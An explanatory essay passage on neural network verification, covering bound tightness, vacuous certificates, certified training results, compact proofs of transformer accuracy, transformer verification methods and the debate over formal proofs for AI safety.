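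Comparisons of verifiers should also separate proofs from counterexamples. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) compared eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers. At least one of three GPU verifiers solved 2,364 of 2,500 problems with colour photographs and ReLU networks, but only 102 of these answers were proofs. All three solved 1,048 of the problems, every one by a counterexample, so average times on these problems would not measure the tightness of the bounds.

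Comparing tools only on problems that all of them solve can also discard most of the evidence. Five CPU verifiers together solved 1,913 of the corresponding digit problems, but only 42 were solved by all five. A single ranking does not show that the tools had different strengths.

Time per problem can make a CPU verifier look worse than its total output would, because it can often work on a different problem on each core, while a GPU verifier typically uses the whole GPU for one problem. König ran every tool with its default settings, as a new user might, whereas competition entrants can adapt their tools to the benchmarks.

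Even results for the same verifier and network can differ between papers. For the digit classifier discussed above, *SDP-CROWN* reports that β-CROWN proved 36% of images in 302 seconds on average. Chiu and colleagues report 39% in 49 seconds, with a limit of 150 seconds. The difference may come from hardware, software versions or settings rather than a change in the method.

The annual competition standardises many of these conditions, but its rules still affect the scores. Ladner and colleagues explain that whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which can total up to six hours, and that a benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it. Teams choose among three machines of equal cost. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points no matter how many problems it leaves unsolved, so a score of 100 doesn't mean that the tool's bounds are tight.

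### What to report

A report of tightness should give readers enough information to separate the verifier's bounds from the attack, the threshold and the computer:

- the network, the input set and the exact property, including its threshold
- the proved bound and the best value found by attack, with the attack's settings
- the exact optimum if known, or the name of the relaxation used in its place
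- the width ratios and unstable neurons for each layer, and how the samples were chosen
- separate counts of proved, refuted and undecided properties
- the time limit, the hardware, the number of problems run at once and any tuning
- how the benchmark was chosen, and the result for each problem

For the running example, the core of such a report could be: "For x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, linear bounds prove y ≤ 3. The exact maximum of y is 2, reached at (1, 0). So the bound proves y ≤ 3.5 but leaves y ≤ 2.5 undecided."

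## When does a valid certificate tell us little?

A valid certificate tells us little if its bound is weak or if nobody doubted the property. In the running example, y ≤ 4 is a weak bound because the true maximum is 2, and a tighter verifier would improve it. Nobody had reason to fear an output above 100, so a certificate for y ≤ 100 is vacuous even if the verifier is exact. Measures of tightness can't reveal this, because they compare a bound with the true maximum or minimum, not with what the user needs to know.

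### Empty and unrealistic input sets

The simplest vacuous certificate covers no inputs. Suppose an engineer wants to check part of the square in the running example and writes x1 ≥ 0.8, x2 ≥ 0.8 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5. Each condition looks reasonable, but no point satisfies all three, because the first two make x1 + x2 at least 1.6. A sound verifier can then prove both y ≤ 2.5 and y ≤ −7. We can test for this by looking for one input that satisfies every condition, or by using the verifier to try to prove something impossible, such as y ≤ −1. If the proof succeeds, either the input set is empty or the verifier is unsound.

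A set can also contain infinitely many points but only one realistic input. Image files typically store 256 levels of brightness, so two different images differ by at least one step in some pixel. A robustness certificate with a radius of 0.9 steps therefore covers only one stored image, the original.

One remedy is to let a generative network define the input set. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a generator takes an image of a handwritten digit and a few numbers that control how far to slant it. The verifier checks the classifier on every image the generator produces from a small range of those numbers. This avoids spending effort on random pixel noise, but the certificate doesn't cover any real slant the generator can't reproduce.

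### Trivial networks and tiny radii

Some properties hold whatever the network has learned. The running example satisfies y ≥ 0 with any weights in its first layer, because its output is a sum of two ReLUs. We can check for such properties by trying to prove them for an untrained network with random weights. Thresholds also need to be chosen with care. TLLVerifyBench, another competition benchmark, uses sampled outputs to choose thresholds that are about equally likely to fall inside or outside the network's output range.

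A constant classifier, such as one that labels every image "cat", is perfectly robust at any radius, so it passes any test that only requires the label to stay the same. Certified accuracy also requires the label to be correct, so this classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten equally common classes. But if 95% of a dataset belonged to one class, a classifier that always predicted that class would reach 95%.

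A property can be worth verifying even if a constant network satisfies it. A network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy property 3 of ACAS Xu, which forbids "clear of conflict" when a fast aircraft is dead ahead. The property still rules out a dangerous mistake, but developers also need to measure whether the advice is useful.

A certificate can also cover too small a range to matter. In the competition's MetaRoom benchmark, for example, a camera moves by up to 0.00001 metres in either direction, or turns by up to 0.00025 degrees. Covering ten centimetres of movement would take 5,000 such certificates, and a full turn would take 720,000. At the other extreme, in the cersyve benchmark, the verifier has to prove properties of control systems with two to six state variables for every state within fixed limits.

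When a network has only a few input variables, we can measure coverage as a share of the input space. For images, that share is practically zero even for a useful set of certificates, so it's more informative to count how many new, realistic inputs fall inside the verified sets. New photographs will almost never fall inside the small boxes around old ones. Certified accuracy on a test set therefore estimates how often the verifier would succeed on similar images, but doesn't guarantee anything about a particular new image.

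### Planting a violation

SoundnessBench hides counterexamples to test verifiers, and we can use the same idea to test a property. Suppose we add 100·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9) to the output of the running example. This term is zero except near the corner (1, 1), where it adds as much as 10. The property y ≤ 2.5 is now false, so the proof should fail. But if the engineer had typed 0.1 instead of 1 as the upper limit on x1, the verifier could still prove the property, because the input set would not contain that corner.

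To test a robustness property for a classifier, we can swap the network's "cat" and "dog" outputs. Every robustness proof for a cat image should then fail. If one still succeeds, the property probably refers to the wrong output. A failed proof is less informative because the swap may only have loosened the verifier's bounds, so we should also run the modified network on the cat image and confirm that its output violates the property.

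### Boxes of sentences

The safeNLP benchmark shows how hard it can be to describe realistic inputs. It covers two small networks that classify sentences, one to detect when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human and the other to detect medical questions. Errors could have legal as well as practical consequences, since EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when users ask.

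The classifiers don't read text directly. A language model called Sentence-BERT first turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. The benchmark's designers built each input set as follows:

1. Take a sentence that the network should recognise.
2. Generate variants by introducing typing errors, changing words, or asking the language model Vicuna to rephrase the sentence.
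3. Compute the embeddings of all the variants.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains them, in a space of 30 dimensions.

The verifier must prove that the classifier, which has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, outputs "positive" everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT.

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls the mismatch between such boxes and the meanings of sentences the embedding gap. In an embedding with only two numbers, two ways of asking a question might lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The box around them also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which may not correspond to any sentence. A third way of asking the question might lie at (1.1, 0.9), just outside the box. In 30 dimensions, a box has about a billion corners, even if the engineer built it from only a few sentences.

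According to Casadio and colleagues, usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. They measure how well a region covers real language by generating new variants of its sentences and checking whether the variants' embeddings fall inside. In their experiments with regions of a fixed shape and size around each sentence, smaller regions were easier to verify but contained fewer new variants. Boxes built from rephrased sentences did better on both measures because of both their size and their shape. Rotating the boxes made them fit the sentences more closely.

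A region can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to humans and asks "are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If its embedding lies in the verified box, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will misclassify this sentence. The researchers therefore recommend reporting such embedding errors alongside the share of regions verified.

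All 1,080 safeNLP properties require the "positive" answer, so a constant network that always gives it would satisfy every one. A chatbot using this network as its classifier would treat every message as a question about whether the chatbot is human. Researchers can still use the benchmark to compare verifiers on fixed networks, but a developer using it to choose a network would also need to test negative examples.

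### Training networks to be certifiable

Developers can make certificates easier to obtain by changing how they train the network, but this usually makes the network less accurate. During training, a program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores poorly. For robustness, the relevant quantity is the worst loss over all allowed changes to an input. Computing it exactly is too expensive, so training methods use estimates:

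loss found by an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from interval bounds.

Adversarial training reduces the attack loss, while certified training also uses the interval loss. A popular method, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average:

(1 − α)·attack loss + α·interval loss.

For example, if the attack loss is 0.3, the interval loss is 1.3 and α is 0.1, the weighted average is 0.4. This can be lower than the worst-case loss, so it doesn't prove anything. That's acceptable during training because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

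VNN-COMP 2026 included six networks trained with this method. The table shows how they performed on 10,000 test images each, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper bound on the share of images that are both correctly classified and robust.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible share |
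|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

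At radius 2/255, the verifier left more images undecided for the wide network, so that network may be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy. At 8/255, the verifier timed out on few images, so the drop from 57.19% to 35.49% comes mostly from images on which the network is vulnerable, and weak bounds explain little of it.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared the two kinds of training more directly. They first trained a "teacher" network against attacks, then trained a certifiable "student" with the same architecture. Their method, AD-CERT, rewards the student for matching the teacher's answers under attack and for having a low interval loss. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

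| Network | Radius | Standard accuracy | Survived attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The teachers may be more robust than the students, but the verifier couldn't prove it. The figure of "about 0%" comes from only ten images per teacher, and the verifier proved none of them robust within 1,000 seconds. A verifier that could prove 10% of images robust would still fail on all ten about a third of the time.

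The weight α on the interval loss controls the trade-off. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues lowered α in steps from 0.05 to 0.0005, and standard accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network classified more images correctly, but it fell sharply once α became too small.

Because every method has such settings, a single pair of accuracies can be misleading. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for each method's best combinations of standard and certified accuracy. At small radii, SABR was generally better for standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the methods performed similarly, and training on plain interval bounds was competitive when standard accuracy mattered more. At this radius, the architecture can matter more than the training method. Melis and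 colleagues list a certified accuracy of 40.39% for SortNet, which doesn't use ReLUs, and at most 35.84% for the ReLU networks.

The published accuracies are also somewhat optimistic, because researchers commonly choose their training settings using the same test images on which they report results. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose settings on separate images, every method did worse on the test set. The individual certificates remain valid, but the share of test images certified overstates the share to expect on new images.

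### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Melis and colleagues note that training on tighter linear relaxations has consistently given worse results than training on looser interval bounds. They cite Jovanović and others, who attribute this to tighter relaxations making the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

This can happen with CROWN's rule for the lower slope of an unstable ReLU, because the slope switches from 1 to 0 as soon as the neuron's range extends further below zero than above it. In the running example, z1 and z2 range from −2 to 2, so both slopes are 1 and the lower limit on y is −2. If training subtracts 0.01 from both pre-activations, they range from −2.01 to 1.99, both slopes switch to 0, and the lower limit jumps to 0. The gradient just before the switch does not reflect this jump. The lower limit from interval bounds is 0 in both cases.

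Training with interval bounds also constrains the network more. In the measurements of propagation tightness, this training made the bounds much tighter on the resulting networks. If the constraint is too strong, the network can't fit the data, so recent methods reduce the weight of the interval loss or apply it to smaller boxes.

Poor tuning may explain some of the disadvantage of tighter bounds. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found settings for CROWN-IBP, which combines linear and interval bounds, that improved its standard accuracy by nearly 6% over the best earlier results on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. CROWN-IBP still didn't match SABR or MTL-IBP at that radius.

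### Compact proofs of accuracy

A robustness certificate covers inputs near a particular one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all its possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs.

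The bound "accuracy is at least 0%" needs no calculation but is vacuous. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. Gross and colleagues looked for proofs between these extremes by working out how the networks solve the task. The attention layer gives more weight to larger numbers, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, then copies the number with the most weight to the output.

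The table shows some of their 102 proof strategies. "Unexplained dimensions" is roughly how many numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes.

| Proof strategy | Average lower bound on accuracy | Calculations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| check simpler sequences | 95.31% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
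| use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| the same, without the averaging step | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| simplify the last number's direct effect, with a crude error bound | 0.0003% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

For comparison, a network that always answered 63 would be right on 6.1% of inputs. The last bound in the table is far below this, so it is practically vacuous, even though the networks are almost perfect.

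The second strategy checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues proved that if one of these transformers is right on all the simpler sequences related to an input, it's also right on that input. Checking only these sequences reduces the number of calculations by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points.

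Shorter proofs bound parts of the network separately, using the worst case for each. As with adding the maximum values of a1 and a2 in the running example, the worst cases may occur at different inputs. The averaging step recovers some of the lost precision. Suppose we want the minimum of f + g, where f = y, g = −y + 0.1·z, and y and z each range from −1 to 1. Adding the separate minima gives −1 − 1.1 = −2.1. If we first move g's average over z, which is −y, into f, the two y terms cancel. This leaves 0.1·z, whose minimum of −0.1 is the true minimum of f + g.

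The quality of the explanation also affects the bound. Several proofs assume that the attention weights depend only on the size of each number. When this assumption was more accurate, Gross and colleagues generally obtained better bounds from proofs of the same length. The remaining differences, which they call structureless noise, are a major obstacle to better bounds. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying the final product causes only a small error, but simplifying each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst way makes the bound vacuous.

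Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof has three steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and find how far its correct answer leads every other answer. Because of the task's symmetry, this takes a single run.
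2. Bound how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
3. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must be right on all of these.

The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. On inspection, 55 of the networks fitted the explanation, and their average bound was 91.7%. A proof based on an earlier explanation gave a bound of 0% for all 100 networks.

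Wu and colleagues treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound as only weak evidence against one. An explanation that gives a vacuous bound may still be partly right, and the researchers may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a proof.

Both studies required people to work out an explanation by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a more automatic approach that uses a crosscoder, a tool that represents the values in many layers of a network as combinations of shared features. The proof bounds the error of this representation layer by layer, much as Murray's method does for rounding errors. If each layer could double the earlier error and then added an error of 1, the bound after ten layers would be 1,023. In experiments on small language models, the method gave non-vacuous bounds for individual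 blocks of ReLU-like neurons, but the accumulated errors were too large for a useful bound on a whole model.

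## How large a model can be certified this way?

Whether a model can be certified depends more on the input set and the kinds of layer than on the number of parameters (weights and constants). VNN-COMP 2026 included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The vision transformers in the competition had only about 70,000, yet the best tools left many of their properties undecided.

### The range in the 2026 competition

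The smallest networks had about a hundred parameters. The table shows some of the others, as Ladner and colleagues describe them.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Input set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | ring-shaped sets of states |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
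| TLLVerifyBench | 17,000–67 million | 2 | the square from −2 to 2 |
| image generation | 500,000–68 million | 5 | small ranges around one setting |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | from one pixel to the whole image |

The best tools settled every ACAS Xu problem, but α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 transformer properties. The designers had made these transformers easier to verify, with only two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. They had also removed the properties that a simple CROWN-like method could prove, so the rest were harder than average.

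The image classifier VGGNet16 has 18 properties to verify, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Some let a single pixel change and others let every pixel change. A proof about one pixel covers changes to at most three numbers (red, green and blue), so it shows very little about how the network handles other changes, however many parameters the network has.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure

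A large network can be easy to verify if few of its ReLUs are unstable. Suppose we shrink the input set of the running example to a square centered at (0.5, −0.25), in which each input can change by up to 0.1. Then z1 lies between 0.05 and 0.45, and z2 between 0.55 and 0.95. Both ReLUs are always active, so y = 2·x1 and the verifier gets the exact maximum, 1.2. On the full square, the same six-weight network had two unstable ReLUs, and the verifier's bound was 3.

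The number of inputs matters too. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer divides the plane along a line, and n lines make at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. For 300 neurons that is 45,151 regions, compared with 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off states. A verifier could check all of these regions, but with thousands of inputs there are too many to check.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to the number of neurons. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in an image, so nine weights and a constant can produce 1,024 neurons from a 32 × 32 image. The TLLVerifyBench networks instead have many parameters relative to their number of neurons, because many of their millions of weights are zero.

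Memory sets a practical limit on model size, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, although the weights may need little of it. VGGNet16's weights take only about 0.55 gigabytes at four bytes each, but a full table of coefficients linking the 3.2 million neurons in its first layer to its 150,528 inputs would take about 1.9 terabytes. A verifier has to compute such a table in pieces or exploit the repeated weights. Contracts between blocks can reduce memory use for deep networks, but with some loss of precision.

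### What attention adds

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or image patches. Each attention head scores pairs of tokens by taking dot products of their vectors, then uses softmax to turn the scores into weights for averaging another set of vectors. All these vectors depend on the uncertain input, so the verifier has to bound products of uncertain numbers twice, once for the scores and once for the average.

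The number of products grows with the length of the text. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads. Together they compute fewer than 8,000 scores on a text of ten tokens and about 72 million on a text of 1,000 tokens. Each score is the sum of 64 products.

Softmax shows why a verifier should keep track of shared inputs. Suppose an attention head used z1 and z2 from the running example as its two scores. The first weight would be

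e^z1/(e^z1 + e^z2) = 1/(1 + e^(z2 − z1)) = 1/(1 + e^(−2·x2)).

Its true range is 0.119 to 0.881. If the verifier does not track that z1 and z2 depend on the same inputs, it computes a range of 0.018 to 0.982.

Layer normalisation causes a different problem. GPT-2 and many other language models use it, and it subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. This turns (0.01, −0.01) into (1, −1) and (−0.01, 0.01) into (−1, 1), so changing each number by 0.02 reverses the output. Implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, but the function is still very steep when the numbers are nearly equal. The competition's transformers instead use batch normalisation, which after training multiplies and shifts each number by fixed amounts, so a verifier can handle it exactly.

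### Zonotopes for attention

DeepT, a verifier from 2021, extended zonotopes to transformers. To multiply two neurons, we can write them with shared noise symbols, as p = c + g1·e1 + g2·e2 + … and q = d + h1·e1 + h2·e2 + …. Their product has three parts:

- a constant, c·d
- a linear part, with coefficient c·hi + d·gi for each symbol ei
- a quadratic part, (g1·e1 + g2·e2 + …)·(h1·e1 + h2·e2 + …).

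The first two already have the form of a zonotope. The verifier bounds the quadratic part and replaces it with a new noise symbol.

DeepT has a fast and a precise way to bound the quadratic part of a product. In the running example, z1·z2 = (e1 + e2)·(e1 − e2) is entirely quadratic. The fast method bounds each factor separately between −2 and 2, so the product lies between −4 and 4. The precise method multiplies out first. The terms in e1·e2 cancel, leaving e1² − e2². Both squares lie between 0 and 1, so the product lies between −1 and 1, which is its true range. But with 1,000 symbols, the precise method has to consider a million pairs, and every nonlinear step adds more symbols.

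DeepT writes softmax in terms of differences between scores, so that shared symbols cancel before it bounds the exponential. It also uses the constraint that the weights add up to 1. The software library boundlab, which computes bounds, includes DeepT's rule for the exponential, which encloses the curve in a region of minimal area.

DeepT can also limit a group of noise symbols jointly. If the inputs of the running example lie in a circle of radius 1, z1 is at most √2, whereas an ordinary zonotope must enclose the circle in a square, which allows z1 to reach 2. DeepT certified average radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. It also gave the first certificates for long texts in which every word could be replaced by a synonym. If each of 20 words has two synonyms, there are about 3.5 billion possible texts. DeepT covers them all with one region, although the embedding gap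 remains because the region also contains points that correspond to no text.

Later methods improved the bounds on products. In the running example, 2·a1, 2·a2 and any weighted average of them are upper bounds on a1·a2. All have the same mean gap from the product over the box, yet 2·a1 gives a limit of 4 and the equal average gives 3. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026) therefore makes the choice of bound an adjustable parameter, much as α-CROWN does with slopes. It also introduces a second family of bounds based on tangents to quadratic functions. Both families outperformed a method that minimises the mean gap, and the improvement in interval bounds grew with depth.

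Earlier work also covered only changes that keep the number of words the same, such as replacing words with synonyms. In *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024) showed that a one-layer model of the GPT type is equivalent to a network that reads its input one token at a time. Their verifier, ARC-Tran, uses this equivalence to handle insertions and deletions as well, tracking how they shift the positions of later words.

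### From BERT-tiny to GPT-2

In September 2026 Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, the team behind NeuralSAT, and their co-author Thanh Le released ZonoGPT, a step towards zonotope-style constraints for large GPT models. Published figures for another zonotope method show how difficult that scale is. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested it on two language models:

| | BERT-tiny | GPT-2 |
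|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.4 million | 124 million |
| Transformer layers | 2 | 12 |
| Output | positive or negative film review | next token, out of 50,257 |
| Inputs tested | 100 | 50 |

The method allows small changes to the numbers that represent the text. It computes the slopes of the outputs with respect to these numbers and encloses the possible outputs in a zonotope. For GPT-2, the property is that the highest-scoring next token stays the same under these changes.

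With changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 GPT-2 inputs (40%). However, these certificates aren't proofs, because one of the bounds is estimated by sampling and then multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the success rate was 54%, but a check found some unsound results. With a factor of 2, no violations appeared across both models and three sizes of change, but the tests covered only 150 different inputs, and a larger sample might have exposed some.

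Other work avoids bounding the whole model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the zonotopes in CORA to single blocks of language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extracts the part of GPT-2 responsible for a particular task and replaces some of it with short programs that a solver can check. It builds on earlier work that removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 models by further training. A proof about the extracted part doesn't automatically apply to the original model.

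*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. That is possible, especially for small input sets, but the GPT-2 results are weak evidence because they rely on a sampled bound and the model has only 124 million parameters.

### What complexity theory rules out

Katz and colleagues turned logical formulas into networks to prove that deciding properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The SAT ReLU benchmark uses a similar construction, and Ladner and colleagues give the exact size of its networks. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden neurons and two outputs. The largest formulas, with 100 variables and up to 500 clauses, need at most 700 hidden neurons in a single layer.

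NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many networks with far more neurons are easy to verify. But unless P equals NP, every complete verifier takes more than polynomial time on some networks.

It is now less clear how fast worst-case verification time must grow with the size of the network. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the hardest 3-SAT formulas take time exponential in the number of variables, and this would have held even for formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables. Those formulas give networks with a proportional number of ReLUs, so the hypothesis implied that verifying some networks with n ReLUs takes time exponential in n. This argument no longer works, because OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

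The refutation affects some published results on verification. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) concluded that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, enumerating regions is essentially the best possible method for problems such as deciding whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output. The refutation removes the basis for that conclusion. Their proofs that several of these problems are NP-hard don't depend on the hypothesis, and neither do Katz and colleagues' theorem or the #P-hardness of finding preimages. Whether P equals NP is still open.

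None of this gives us a fast verifier. To use a 3-SAT algorithm on a network, we would have to translate the network's arithmetic into a formula, which could have vastly more variables than the network has ReLUs. An algorithm that takes less than exponential time can still be hopelessly slow. One that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would need about 2^50,000 steps for n = 1,000,000.

### The dispute over proofs for advanced AI

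Some researchers want proofs to play a central part in making advanced AI safe. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

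The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of a certain kind of harm.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives proofs of this general form for some small systems. In one of them, a neural network steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. The world model assumes that the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and that the sensor is off by at most 0.25. At each step, the car's position changes by its velocity plus the wind speed, and the network's output is added to the car's velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives.

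Only one property of the network is needed. If the latest sensor reading, s_new, and the one before it, s_old, are both within 3.25 of the centre, the output must be less than 1.25 away from −2·s_new + s_old. We can then prove safety as follows:

1. From the equations of motion, the next position is 2·p_new − p_old + output + change in wind, where p_new and p_old are the last two positions.
2. With perfect readings and an output of exactly −2·p_new + p_old, everything would cancel except the change in wind, which is at most 1.
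3. Sensor errors add at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the network's deviation adds less than 1.25.
4. The next position is therefore less than 1 + 0.75 + 1.25 = 3 from the centre, and the next reading is less than 3.25 from it. The network's property applies again, so the argument repeats forever.

A neural network verifier can prove the property of the network, which has just two inputs, and a theorem prover can check the rest. Daggitt and colleagues also proved that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely in a continuous-time model. They believe this is the first such result in a general-purpose theorem prover.

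Critics doubt that the approach can extend to the risks people worry about most. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof gives certainty only about a mathematical model, and that the important threats involve systems too complex to model and measure accurately, such as human bodies and societies. The proof in the car example also depends on its world model. If the wind can change by 1.5, step 4 gives 3.5 instead of 3, and the proof fails even though the network hasn't changed.

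The other objection is that nobody knows how to specify harm. There is no formula for "don't manipulate the user" as there is for "stay within 3 units of the centre". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* says that researchers have no adequate mathematical description even of how wording can change while the meaning stays the same. It adds that most defences, including training on human feedback, have no provable guarantees.

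Proponents' best reply is that a world model can be cautious without being accurate. The car proof covers every wind within a limit, without predicting the wind. If the chance of wind exceeding that limit is at most one in a million per step, the chance of it happening at any point in 1,000 steps is at most 0.1%, which gives a quantitative guarantee. Proponents also suggest starting with narrow tasks where we can define harm, and using AI to help write the models and proofs.

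This reply works for the car but is less convincing for open-ended systems. If a model allows for every conceivable human reaction, there may be no useful action that anyone can prove safe. Somebody still has to justify the figure of one in a million. The results from 2026 support the proponents' case where a few equations describe the environment and the harm, but they don't show that anyone can write such equations for a general-purpose assistant.

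### How much depends on certifying the network

Daggitt and colleagues' proof of safety applies to any controller with the required property, however it works inside. A layer-by-layer certificate is one way to establish this property, so the proposal doesn't depend entirely on such certificates.

A simpler way to keep the output close to −2·s_new + s_old would be to add a few lines of ordinary code that replace any output too far from it with the nearest permitted value. The car would then be safe with any network, even an untrained one, and we would only have to verify the code. This approach needs a safe range that a computer can check quickly. Steering commands have one, but most of the advice a chatbot gives does not.

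Researchers can also verify what an AI system produces instead of the system itself. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Users don't have to trust Claude, because a proof checker can confirm the proofs. This supports the hope that AI can greatly reduce the effort needed to produce proofs, but software is a favourable case because its behaviour already has a precise mathematical description.

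When a guarantee depends on a particular network, users also need to know that this network is the one running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a response came from a model the provider had committed to. Such a proof would be just as valid for a harmful response, so it could complement a safety certificate but not replace one.
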